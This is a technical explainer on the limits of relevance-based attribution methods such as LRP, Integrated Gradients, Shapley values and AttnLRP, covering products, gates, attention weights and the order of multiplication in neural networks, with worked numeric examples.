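# Limits of relevance-based attribution for attention, dynamic routing, and text or tabular models

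## What does a relevance score claim, and when is the claim exact?

Relevance-based attribution methods explain a single output of a neural network. Each method takes a number the network has produced, such as its score for "this image shows a rooster", and divides it into shares, one for each input. The inputs may be pixels, words or the columns of a table, and an input's share is its relevance. A positive share counts as evidence for the output, and a negative share counts as evidence against it. The best-known method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts at the output and passes relevance back one layer at a time until it reaches the inputs.

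Researchers use relevance scores to find out what a model relies on. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues recall a competition-winning image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs, which accuracy figures alone would be unlikely to reveal.

The division is exact for a network that only adds up weighted inputs. Modern networks also multiply signals, make them compete, and let the input determine which parts of the network run. For these operations, the arithmetic no longer fixes the shares, so the method's designer has to choose them.

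### Conservation and the epsilon rule

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP for image classifiers. They wanted a heatmap, a copy of the image in which colour shows how much each pixel contributed to the score. Their definition prescribes no algorithm. It lists constraints, and any procedure that meets them counts as LRP. The main constraint is conservation, which requires relevance to have the same total at every layer:

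f(x) = … = Σ R⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σ R⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σ R⁽¹⁾

Here f(x) is the output for the input x, each sum runs over all the units of one layer, and layer 1 is the input layer.

The method soon spread beyond images. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied it to text classifiers, giving each input variable a score for or against each possible class. Samek and colleagues describe a version for recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep an internal state. Ding and colleagues applied LRP to attention layers in 2017 using the standard rules. In *AttnLRP* (2024), Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues derived new rules for the parts of a transformer that the standard ones do not fit.

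A propagation rule states how one layer divides its relevance. In an ordinary layer, neuron j multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢⱼ, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and so obtains zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ. It then applies some nonlinear function to zⱼ. The epsilon rule divides the neuron's relevance Rⱼ in proportion to input times weight:

R(i←j) = xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

An input that feeds several neurons receives the sum of the relevance they pass back. The rule includes the small constant ε because zⱼ can be close to zero when large positive and negative terms cancel. Suppose a neuron receives 6 and −5.99, so that zⱼ = 0.01, and has a relevance of 1. Without ε, the two inputs get 600 and −599. With ε = 0.1, they get about 54.5 and −54.5, but only about 0.09 of the original relevance reaches the layer below. A larger ε makes the scores more stable but conserves less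 relevance, and Bach and colleagues point out that a very large ε absorbs the relevance completely.

### One neuron in numbers

For example, a single neuron with two inputs, no bias and no nonlinearity might compute f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. At x = (3, 4), the output is 6 − 4 = 2. With ε near zero, the epsilon rule gives x₁ the share (6/2) · 2 = 6 and x₂ the share (−4/2) · 2 = −4. The shares sum to the output, 2, as conservation requires.

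We can check these relevances independently against leave-one-out effects. The leave-one-out effect of an input is the change in the output when that input alone is removed, f(x) − f(x without i). Setting x₁ to zero changes the output to −4, a drop of 6. Setting x₂ to zero changes it to 6, a drop of −4. Each effect equals the input's relevance, and You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that the same holds for any purely linear network. Much of LRP's practical appeal comes from this agreement, because leave-one-out needs a new run of the model for every input, whereas LRP needs about one backward pass for all of them.

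So for a linear model, a relevance score is a testable prediction of how much the output will fall if the input is replaced with zero. The choice of zero matters because if the natural value of an absent x₁ were 1, removing it would lower the output by 4, but the epsilon rule would still give it a score of 6.

Adding a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, changes the neuron to f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂). At (3, 4) the output is still 2. Because a ReLU has one input and one output, LRP passes all the relevance through it, and the scores stay at 6 and −4. Removing x₂ still raises the output by 4, from 2 to 6, which matches its score of −4. But removing x₁ gives 2·0 − 4 = −4, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the output falls by only 2, although the score of x₁ is 6.

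On this run x₁ supplied 6 units, 4 of which offset x₂. If x₁ is removed, the ReLU blocks the negative remainder, so the output falls by only 2. The score of 6 correctly describes x₁'s contribution to the output on this run, but it overstates the effect of removing x₁ by a factor of three. Contribution and removal effect are equal in a linear model, which makes it easy to treat them as the same in models where they differ.

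### Why conservation does not pick a rule

Conservation does not uniquely determine the scores, even for this neuron. A rule that divides relevance equally gives each input 1 and also conserves the total. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, illustrate this with two deliberately poor heatmaps, one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and one that puts everything on the first pixel. Both conserve the total, and neither contains a negative score. Bach and colleagues had already given a subtler example, a rule that weights inputs by the absolute size of their terms. For this neuron, it would assign 1.2 and 0.8, giving x₂ a positive score even though x₂ lowers the output.

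Montavon and colleagues developed deep Taylor decomposition to try to derive rules that earlier work had chosen by judgement. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen reference point by a linear one: the value at that point plus, for each input, the slope times the distance from the point. Each input's slope-times-distance term is its share. Expanding a whole deep network in one step works badly, because its slopes are noisy and suitable reference points are hard to find, so the method expands each neuron separately, around a point where that neuron's relevance is zero, and passes the shares down layer by layer. In general, the value at the reference point and the approximation error are left over and belong to no input. Achtibat and colleagues combine them into a bias term, which absorbs part of the relevance, as a neuron's own bias does. With a bias of 1, the linear neuron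 above would output 3; the inputs would still receive 6 and −4, and the bias would receive the remaining 1. One can treat the bias as an extra unit and count its relevance in the total, or spread its share over the inputs, which here gives 6.5 and −3.5. Spreading makes the inputs' shares add up to the output, but credits them with a contribution that came from the bias.

The neuron also shows how much the relevances depend on the reference point. Its output is zero along the line x₂ = 2x₁, and points on that line are candidates. The nearest one to (3, 4) is (2.2, 4.4), and expanding there gives relevances of 1.6 and 0.4. For a general neuron, the same choice gives the w²-rule, which divides relevance in proportion to squared weights. Reducing only the input that pushed the output up leads to (2, 4) and relevances of 2 and 0. This choice gives the z⁺-rule, which divides relevance among positive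 contributions only. A point next to the origin again gives the epsilon rule's 6 and −4. All these rules conserve relevance and have a derivation. Choosing among them means choosing a reference point, and there are at least reasons to prefer some points over others. The reference point should be close to the actual input, and it should be an input that could occur.

Montavon and colleagues tested their rules on a small network that received two handwritten digits side by side and had to output 100 if one of them was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and zero otherwise. For each image they compared the output with the sum of the pixel scores. A single expansion of the whole function around a nearby reference point lost a large fraction of the relevance, while the layer-wise version conserved it, as they had proved it would. This is good evidence for the algebra but weak evidence that the scores land on the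 right pixels, because a heatmap that assigned the entire output to the first pixel would have passed the same comparison. Whether the scores land on the right pixels has to be judged from the heatmaps themselves, which did place most of the relevance on the digit to be detected.

### Other scores, and ways to compare them

The simplest alternative to LRP is gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to it. For the ReLU neuron at (3, 4), the derivatives are 2 and −1, so the scores are again 6 and −4. The scores match because, in a network of linear layers and ReLUs, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 divides by zⱼ and then multiplies by a relevance that is itself zⱼ times a derivative. The zⱼ cancels, leaving input times gradient. The two methods differ when ε is above 0, when LRP uses other rules, or when the network contains other kinds of layer.

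A gradient only registers what happens in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, which can mislead. Let f(x) = min(x, 1) and x = 2. The function is flat at 2, so gradient times input gives zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if x went to zero. Integrated Gradients repairs this by adding up gradients along the way. It needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for "feature absent". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced the method, suggests a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. The attribution follows the straight line from baseline to input:

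IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the input change, 2, by the average slope, ½, gives 1, which is the full change in the output.

In general, the attributions of Integrated Gradients sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. It resembles conservation, but the total is measured relative to the baseline output f(x′), so it equals f(x) only if that output is zero. Completeness implies a weaker property, sensitivity, which requires a feature to receive a non-zero score if the input and baseline differ only in that feature and produce different outputs. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning.

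Shapley values, which come from game theory, also start from a baseline. They average an input's effect over every possible order of switching the inputs on. In the ReLU neuron, x₁ adds 6 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, for an average of 4. x₂ adds 0 if it comes first and −4 if it comes second, for an average of −2.

| Scores for max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (3, 4), output 2 | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
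| Epsilon rule, ε near zero | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| w²-rule | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| z⁺-rule | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 4) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out, removed input set to zero | 2 | −4 | −2 |

Although this neuron is fully known, the score for x₁ ranges from 1 to 6, only because the methods define a contribution differently. The leave-one-out effects are the only scores in the table that do not add up to the output. When a model is not linear, a method whose scores must add up to a fixed total cannot match the effects of single removals on every input.

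Reasonable axioms alone do not determine a relevance score, because no axiom supplies the baseline. In the table, changing the baseline moves the score of x₁ from 6 to 2. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the claim that Integrated Gradients is the only method to satisfy certain desirable axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is more guarded: several different sets of axioms single out the straight-line method, but each proof fixes the class of admissible attributions and the path in advance.

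One of those axioms, implementation invariance, requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same explanation. Suppose we rebuild the neuron so that a first layer copies x₁ twice and x₂ once, and the next adds the copies with weights 1, 1 and −1 before the ReLU. The function is the same, but the w²-rule's scores change from 1.6 and 0.4 to about 1.33 and 0.67, because x₁ now receives two of three equal shares. The epsilon rule gives the same scores after this change, but LRP as a family does not satisfy the axiom, and You and colleagues show that the rules for attention also violate it.

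How much it matters that relevance scores vary with a network's wiring depends on what one wants explained. If one wants the function explained, such scores contain information about something else. Samek and colleagues regard LRP's use of the network's structure as its strength, since it avoids the noise of whole-network gradients, and its dependence on that structure as the drawback. A defender can add that the wiring is part of how this model reached its output. That defence is available to someone who reads the scores as an account of the computation, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know what the output would have been without a given word, because that depends only on the function.

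The usual empirical check of relevance scores is the deletion test, which removes inputs one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records how fast the model's output changes. A steep drop supports the scores. Bach and colleagues ran an early version on handwritten digits, with pixel values from −1 for white to 1 for black, and removed a pixel by flipping its sign. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels sharply lowered the model's output for the correct digit and turned a 3 into an 8. Flipping pixels with scores near zero had little effect until many had been flipped. Achtibat and colleagues delete inputs in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and measure the area between the two curves. The results of all these tests depend on what replaces the deleted inputs.

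### The parts of a transformer block

Most of the difficult cases arise in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes these vectors through a stack of identically designed blocks.

Inside a block, an attention layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key is a single number, the attention logit, which measures how well the two match. The softmax function turns a token's logits into positive weights that sum to one, and the output for that token is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and dₖ for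 the length of a key:

Z = QKᵀ / √dₖ,  A = softmax(Z),  O = AV,  where softmaxᵢ(z) = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

In softmax, raising one token's logit lowers the weights of the others. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the second logit rises to 2, both weights become 0.5, so the first token loses influence even though its own logit hasn't changed.

The block adds the result of attention to the vector it started from. This residual connection carries the earlier information forward alongside the new. A small feed-forward network, built from ordinary layers like those above, then processes each token separately, again with a residual connection. Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a steady scale. RMSNorm divides every entry by the root mean square of all entries, while LayerNorm subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Both then multiply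 the result by learned factors.

Bach and colleagues stated that LRP can directly handle layers that add up terms, each depending on only one input, and then apply a function to the sum. The learned projections, residual additions and feed-forward layers all have this form. The products of queries with keys and of attention weights with values do not, and neither do softmax and normalisation, where every output depends on all the inputs through a shared denominator. Bach and colleagues already used a Taylor approximation for a normalisation step common in the image networks of their day.

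### Three assumptions

Relevance scores presuppose that contributions add up. If they do, the only task is to find each contribution. Samek and colleagues observe that for a function such as x·y, the two inputs matter only jointly near the origin, and any division of relevance between them needs a justification from outside the formula.

The scores also treat the path of the computation as fixed. LRP divides relevance along the path the signal took on one run, including which neurons were active. Changing the input can change that path, as when removing x₁ switched off the ReLU neuron. Attention and mixture-of-experts models allow larger changes. In attention, the weights that control how much information passes between tokens depend on the input. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few sub-networks, called experts, for each token, so deleting a word can send the computation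 through parameters that weren't used to produce the output being explained. With any such dynamic routing, scores that describe one run can differ from the effect of changing the input.

Finally, what an input means can depend on other inputs, although giving each input its own score suggests otherwise. In Bach and colleagues' digit example, the strongest evidence for a 4 included the blank pixels at its top, because ink there would close the loop and make a 9. Those blank pixels support "4" only in combination with the strokes around them, and a heatmap with one number per pixel can't show that dependence. The same problem arises with the word "not" in a sentence and with a table column whose content is largely repeated in another column.

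## How should relevance be divided when two signals are multiplied?

Suppose a network multiplies two signals, so that f(x, y) = x·y. At (3, 4) the output is 12, and setting either input or both to zero lowers it by 12. No two scores can add up to reproduce all three effects. Scores of 12 and 12 match the single removals but add up to 24, while scores that add up to 12 understate the effect of at least one removal. Unlike in a sum, each input's contribution to a product depends on the other input, and x contributes nothing when y is zero, so the 12 belongs to the two inputs jointly.

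A Taylor expansion around a reference point (a, b) shows how much freedom this leaves:

xy = ab + b(x − a) + a(y − b) + (x − a)(y − b)

Expanding the product xy around a reference point (a, b) gives ab + b(x − a) + a(y − b) + (x − a)(y − b). The term b(x − a) is the share of x, a(y − b) is the share of y, and the last term belongs to neither alone. Deep Taylor decomposition uses a reference point where the output is zero, and a product has many. Suppose x = 3 and y = 4, so the output is 12. With the reference point (0, 4), x gets all 12. With (3, 0), y gets all 12. With the origin, both shares are zero and the joint term is 12. Expanding at the input itself, which Achtibat and colleagues identify with gradient times input, gives each factor 12, so the shares add up to 12 more than the output. So gradient times input, which matches the epsilon rule in networks of linear layers and ReLUs, no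 longer does once a network contains products, as *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) points out.

### Equal shares

AttnLRP, the LRP variant for transformers, gives each factor half of the product's relevance, here 6 and 6. The Shapley value with a zero baseline gives the same split, because x adds 0 if it comes first and 12 if it comes second, an average of 6. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) also gives this split.

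In attention, the products sit inside a matrix multiplication. Each entry Oⱼₚ of the output is a sum of products AⱼᵢVᵢₚ, one for every token i that token j attends to. AttnLRP gives an attention weight the relevance

R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε·sign(Oⱼₚ)) · R(Oⱼₚ)

and gives a value Vᵢₚ the same expression, summed over j instead of p. The formula combines two steps. It divides the relevance among the products in proportion to their size, as the epsilon rule would, and then halves each product's portion between its factors. For instance, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on values of 4 and 8 produce 3 + 2 = 5. If the output's relevance is 5, the products receive 3 and 2, so the weights get 1.5 and 1, and so do the values.

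Dividing relevance equally between two multiplied signals treats them as interchangeable and assumes that zero represents the absence of each. This is reasonable for a query and a key, which enter their product in the same way, but harder to defend when one signal is a gate that controls how much of the other passes through.

### Everything to the signal

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed a rule for such valves in long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. An LSTM is a recurrent network that keeps what it has read in memory cells. At step t it updates a cell by

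cₜ = iₜ·zₜ + fₜ·cₜ₋₁

where zₜ is the new signal and cₜ₋₁ the old content. The input gate iₜ and the forget gate fₜ are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word and its own previous output. The rule gives all of a product's relevance to the signal, or to the old content, and none to the gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, call it signal-take-all. Their motivation is that designers introduced gates to control the flow of information and did not mean them to be information themselves.

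Gates still influence the scores under this rule. With a forget gate of 0.9 at every step, a contribution from 20 steps back shrinks to about 12% of its original size, and its relevance shrinks by the same factor. But the gate receives no relevance, so it passes none on to the words that determined its value.

Signal-take-all differs from equal shares in the baseline it uses for the gate. Suppose a half-open gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4 to give 2, and the Shapley values use a signal baseline of zero. If the gate's baseline is also zero, the gate and signal get 1 each. If the gate's baseline is its actual value, 0.5, the gate gets 0 and the signal gets 2, which is signal-take-all. If the baseline is a fully open gate, the gate gets −1 and the signal gets 3, because the gate held back half of what could have passed. Each split correctly answers a different question, and the network's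 arithmetic doesn't determine which one is relevant.

Arras and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for their choice. They model the product's relevance as proportional to σ(g)·tanh(s), where g and s are the gate's and the signal's inputs, σ is the sigmoid function, and tanh squashes the signal into the range from −1 to 1. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so the product is zero only where s = 0. The nearest such point has the same g, so the gate's term vanishes in the Taylor expansion around that point. The signal's term is only approximate because tanh flattens out. At g = 0 and s = 2, for example, the product is about 0.48, but the linear term is 1. If the identity or a ReLU replaces tanh, the linear term equals the product and the derivation is exact. If the signal also goes through a sigmoid, the derivation fails because the product is never zero and there is no such point to expand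 around.

Researchers compared four rules for dividing relevance between a gate g and a signal s: giving it all to the signal (signal-take-all), splitting it equally, splitting it in proportion to g and s, and splitting it in proportion to their absolute values. They used a small LSTM that sorts film-review sentences into five classes from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy. They deleted up to five words from each of 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words, starting with the highest-scoring words if the model had classified the sentence correctly and the lowest-scoring words if it had not. Signal-take-all did about as well as direct occlusion at finding the words that supported the correct class. The other three rules were almost equivalent to deleting words at random.

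The recurrence may account for much of this large gap. With equal shares, the memory's portion halves at every forget gate, so ten steps back only about a thousandth of a contribution arrives through the memory. The rest has gone to the gates and then to the words that set them. A transformer has no such chain of gates along the sentence, so the result is strong evidence against equal shares in LSTMs but much weaker evidence against them elsewhere.

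Signal-take-all works poorly for words that matter because they open or close a gate. If "not" works by shutting out the next word's signal, it gets no relevance by that route. Arras and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they built a task with known correct scores, in which an LSTM adds or subtracts two numbers from a longer sequence. Markers usually flag the two numbers, but they removed them because it is unclear what relevance a marker should receive. This makes the test cleaner, but it also leaves out the case on which the rules disagree most. They also propose changing the LSTM to suit the rule better, by removing the current word's direct connection to the gates so that relevance can reach it only through the signal.

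### Gated feed-forward layers

Products of this kind are common in current language models. Llama and Qwen models, among others, use a feed-forward layer that computes two projections of each token's vector x and multiplies them entry by entry:

h = SiLU(W₁x) ⊙ (W₂x),  where SiLU(g) = g·σ(g)

The LSTM rule of giving all relevance to the signal does not carry over directly to layers that multiply a gate, SiLU(W₁x), by a signal, W₂x. The derivation above relied on a gate that never reaches zero, but SiLU(g) is zero at g = 0 and slightly negative below it. An entry of the product is therefore zero when either g or the signal u is zero. If g = 2 and u = 3, the product is 1.76 · 3 ≈ 5.28, and the nearest zero is at g = 0 with u unchanged. A linear expansion there assigns everything to the gate, the reverse of the LSTM result, and accounts for only 3 of the 5.28. Favouring the signal in these layers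 thus requires an argument from the roles of the two branches, which are less distinct than in an LSTM because the "gate" also carries magnitude and sign.

Equal shares would give each branch 2.64. Both branches read the same token's vector, so the choice of rule affects which entries of the vector receive relevance, but not the token's total at this layer. Suppose an earlier attention layer took the entry used by g from the word "not" and the entry used by u from "good". Equal shares send 2.64 towards each word, while signal-take-all sends all 5.28 towards "good". This difference is easy to overlook because it appears in the word scores only after relevance is passed back through that earlier layer.

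### Three factors and the order of multiplication

When a network multiplies more than two signals, equal shares also depend on how the multiplications are grouped. You et al. show this with y = x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. A network that computes (x₁x₂)·x₃ gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, whose factors get 6 each. A network that computes x₁·(x₂x₃) gives 12 to x₁ and 6 to each of the others. The relevances of x₁ and x₃ are swapped, even though the two networks have the same output and gradients for every input.

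| Scores for x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), output 24 | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal shares, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Everything to x₃ as the signal | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out, removed input set to zero | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

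Signal-take-all assigns the same relevance under either bracketing, provided that x₃ counts as the signal in both networks. Someone has to make that choice, because the formula does not specify which factor is the signal.

The gated layer has the same ambiguity, because SiLU(g)·u equals σ(g)·g·u. Software normally computes SiLU as a single operation, so equal shares give g and u 2.64 each. If a program multiplied g by u before applying the sigmoid factor, σ(g) would receive 2.64, all of which would pass to g. The other 2.64 would be split equally between g and u, for final scores of 3.96 and 1.32.

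To test the effect on real inputs, You et al. used linear attention, which omits the softmax. Attention is then the matrix product QKᵀV, which is the same whether the program multiplies queries by keys first or keys by values first. They built one network for each order and gave both the same weights. Each network took handwritten digits as input, shrunk to 14×14 pixels and presented as a sequence of 196 pixels, and classified about 85% of them correctly. They computed relevance maps and leave-one-out effects for every image, setting removed pixels to zero.

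The two networks compute the same function, but their AttnLRP maps correlated with each other at 0.79. The maps' correlations with the leave-one-out effects were about 0.07 and −0.07. Integrated Gradients is implementation-invariant, so it produced identical maps for both networks, but those maps correlated with the leave-one-out effects at −0.37. Implementation invariance removes one source of arbitrariness, but it does not ensure that the scores predict the effect of removing an input.

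A short calculation shows where the 0.79 could come from. If the network has no bias terms, let qᵢ be the score of pixel i when all relevance flows back through the queries, and define kᵢ and vᵢ in the same way for keys and values. With ε near zero, AttnLRP yields

queries and keys first: ¼qᵢ + ¼kᵢ + ½vᵢ
keys and values first: ½qᵢ + ¼kᵢ + ¼vᵢ

and Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline yields a third of each. The two AttnLRP maps differ by a quarter of vᵢ − qᵢ, so one would expect them to be similar without coinciding. Passing everything through the values gives vᵢ in both networks. This is the policy of CP-LRP, which treats attention weights much as Arras and colleagues treat gates, and in a separate experiment on the transformer BERT You and colleagues find it closer to leave-one-out than AttnLRP.

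The correlations with leave-one-out deserve more caution than the 0.79. You and colleagues divided every map by its sum before comparing them. Dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every score and of that image's correlation, so this step could account for some of the −0.37. Two AttnLRP maps of the same output should have roughly equal sums, so the step is less likely to have distorted their agreement. The result is also limited because ordinary transformers place a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out reordering them. The experiment shows that the rule is sensitive to implementation, but not how often two real transformers would differ in this way.

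### Rewriting the network, or explaining its primitive operations

One reply is canonisation, which means rewriting a network into a standard form before explaining it. This works for batch normalisation in image networks because, after training, the layer applies a fixed scale and shift that can be merged into the preceding convolution. Networks that differ only in whether this merge has been done then get the same explanation. You et al. credit the technique with stabilising explanations of convolutional networks, but note that it does not change the rules for products and softmax. The merge also does not work for LayerNorm in transformers, because its scale depends on the input.

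For products alone, we can standardise the division by collecting all the factors and sharing the relevance equally among them, which turns 6, 6, 12 into 8, 8, 8. Sums complicate this. In (x₁x₂ + x₃)·x₄, equal shares give x₄ half of the relevance, but if we first multiply out to x₁x₂x₄ + x₃x₄, x₄ gets a third of one term's relevance and half of the other's. Choosing the multiplied-out form as standard would settle the matter for polynomials, except when factors repeat. In x₁·x₁·x₂, counting factors gives x₁ two thirds of the relevance, as Integrated Gradients does, while the Shapley value gives it half. The multiplied-out form also wouldn't cover transformers, which aren't polynomials because they have softmax and normalisation between their products. You et al. think that treating a whole attention block as one unit is promising, but they do not work out a rule for it.

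Lee and Millan Arias (2025) take the opposite approach in *Always Keep Your Promises* with a method called DynamicLRP. Most LRP software attaches rules to modules, the named building blocks of a model's code, and needs new rules whenever an architecture introduces a new block. DynamicLRP attaches them to primitive operations such as additions and matrix multiplications. Deep-learning libraries already record these operations in a graph to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP propagates relevance backwards through the same graph. However, the library stores only the values needed for gradients. An addition has a gradient of 1 for both inputs, so the library doesn't keep them, although LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore leaves that division pending, continues backwards through the graph until it finds a stored value, recomputes the missing inputs from there and completes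 the division. The paper calls each pending division a promise.

With rules for 47 types of operation, the method covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama, Qwen and the state-space model Mamba. It matched AttnLRP in a deletion test on an image transformer, where both methods had an area of 1.46 between their two deletion curves. For that test, Lee and Millan Arias sent relevance only through the final matrix multiplication in attention and skipped the softmax.

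The method gives the same scores to two programs that execute the same operations, however the code is packaged. The scores still depend on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues describe, because the graph preserves that order. The expressions (x₁x₂)x₃ and x₁(x₂x₃) produce different graphs, and an equal split at each multiplication again gives 6, 6, 12 for the first and 12, 6, 6 for the second. For matrix products, Lee and Millan Arias build on AttnLRP's halved formula, which also depends on the order of multiplication.

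Assigning relevance operation by operation can also make the scores depend on how a model is implemented. For an addition c = a + b, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute values of a and b. This rule gave the inputs of the neuron 2x₁ − x₂ scores of 1.2 and 0.8 at (3, 4). A program that computes the neuron's two terms separately and then adds them would produce those scores, but one that computes the neuron as a single matrix multiplication would produce the epsilon rule's 6 and −4. The deletion test could not reveal this difference because it compares methods on a single implementation of a model.

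A more recent package, Alasad's *autoLRP* (2026), also works on the recorded operations and has a setting that lets the user choose between AttnLRP and CP-LRP for attention products. To apply a rule that treats the two factors differently, the software has to determine which one holds the softmax weights, because the multiplication itself doesn't indicate this.

### Scores for pairs and groups

All these difficulties come from assigning a joint effect to single inputs, and a method can avoid them by scoring combinations instead. BiLRP, by Eberle and colleagues, does this for models that measure how alike two images are. Such a model computes a list of features for each image, multiplies matching features and adds up the products. Suppose one feature has the value 5 in the first image, where patches A and B supply 3 and 2, and the value 4 in the second, where patches C and D supply 1 and 3.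 Then

5 · 4 = (3 + 2)(1 + 3) = 3 + 9 + 2 + 6

The four terms are the scores of the pairs A–C, A–D, B–C and B–D. They add up to the product, and the product doesn't have to be divided between the two images. Ordinary propagation rules still divide the 5 into 3 and 2, so any arbitrary choices in those rules affect the pair scores.

A theoretical argument also supports scoring groups. You et al. cite a 2025 result by an overlapping team that no method that scores features individually can faithfully explain polynomial functions with correlated inputs. The product xy already shows why individual scores fail on removals. Correlation also makes the data less helpful. If x and y are always present or absent together, the data contain only their joint effect of 12 and no example of either input alone. That team responded with a network that learns groups of features during training and bases its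 attributions on them. A group score of 24 for x₁, x₂ and x₃ together is correct however the network brackets the product.

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) brings group scores and ordinary LRP into one scheme by describing existing LRP methods as computing the relevance of sets of walks, or routes through the network. An input's score is the sum of the relevance of the walks that end there, and the score for a part of the network is the sum over a different set. This makes it easier to examine the relevance of groups. When two signals are multiplied, however, the relevance of each walk still depends on the propagation rule.

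Combinations are hard to read in large numbers. The 196 pixels of a 14×14 digit image form 19,110 pairs. Linear attention multiplies three signals, so describing it requires triples, and there are 1,235,780 of those. A method can report only the strongest combinations or learn a few groups in advance, but what the reader sees then depends on how the method selected them. Groups may also overlap. If a word belongs to one group that supports the output and another that opposes it, a single colour cannot show both. An ordinary heatmap requires a score for each individual input, so the combined scores have to be divided. The obvious way is to split each pair's score equally between its two members, which for xy gives 6 and 6 again.

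## Can relevance be passed back through attention weights?

An attention layer multiplies attention weights by values, so a propagation rule has to specify how much relevance to assign to the weights. Any relevance assigned to them must then pass back through the softmax to the logits, and from the logits to the queries and keys. CP-LRP assigns the weights no relevance, which avoids the softmax. AttnLRP assigns them half and has a rule for the softmax. Both methods respond to the weaknesses of the simpler practice of reading the weights themselves as the explanation.

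### Reading the weights directly

In the earlier example, attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on values of 4 and 8 gave an output of 3 + 2 = 5. The first token has 75% of the attention but contributes only 60% of the output. If its value were 0, it would contribute nothing, and if its value were negative, it would lower the output, but its weight would still be 0.75. Attention weights are also shared across outputs. A film review classifier computes its "positive" and "negative" scores from the same weights, so the weights can't show which words favour which score.

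*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports nearly identical average attention weights when a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word and when it disobeyed. At the step where the model either used the word or avoided it, its attention to the word's mention in the instruction averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. Its attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. These figures are averages over layers and over heads, the parallel attention computations within each layer, so they could hide a difference in a single head that decided the outcome.

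*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested in two ways whether attention weights explain a model's output, according to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023). It compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out effects and found no consistent correlation. It also shuffled the weights, or searched for very different ones, and found many alternatives that left the output almost unchanged. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) objected that the search treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them and chose a new set separately for each input, which a trained model can't do. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), it also found that the alternative weights performed less reliably than the learned ones.

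The objection weakens the second test but doesn't affect the finding that the correlation is missing. Alternative weights are easy to find when tokens have similar values. If both values above were 5, any division of attention would give an output of 5.

Attention rollout, described in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020), extends the approach to a whole network. It averages the attention matrices of each layer's heads, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. The product shows how much attention connects each input token to each final position. It correlated better than raw weights did with input gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens. But rollout still ignores the values and feed-forward layers, and it produces the same map for every class.

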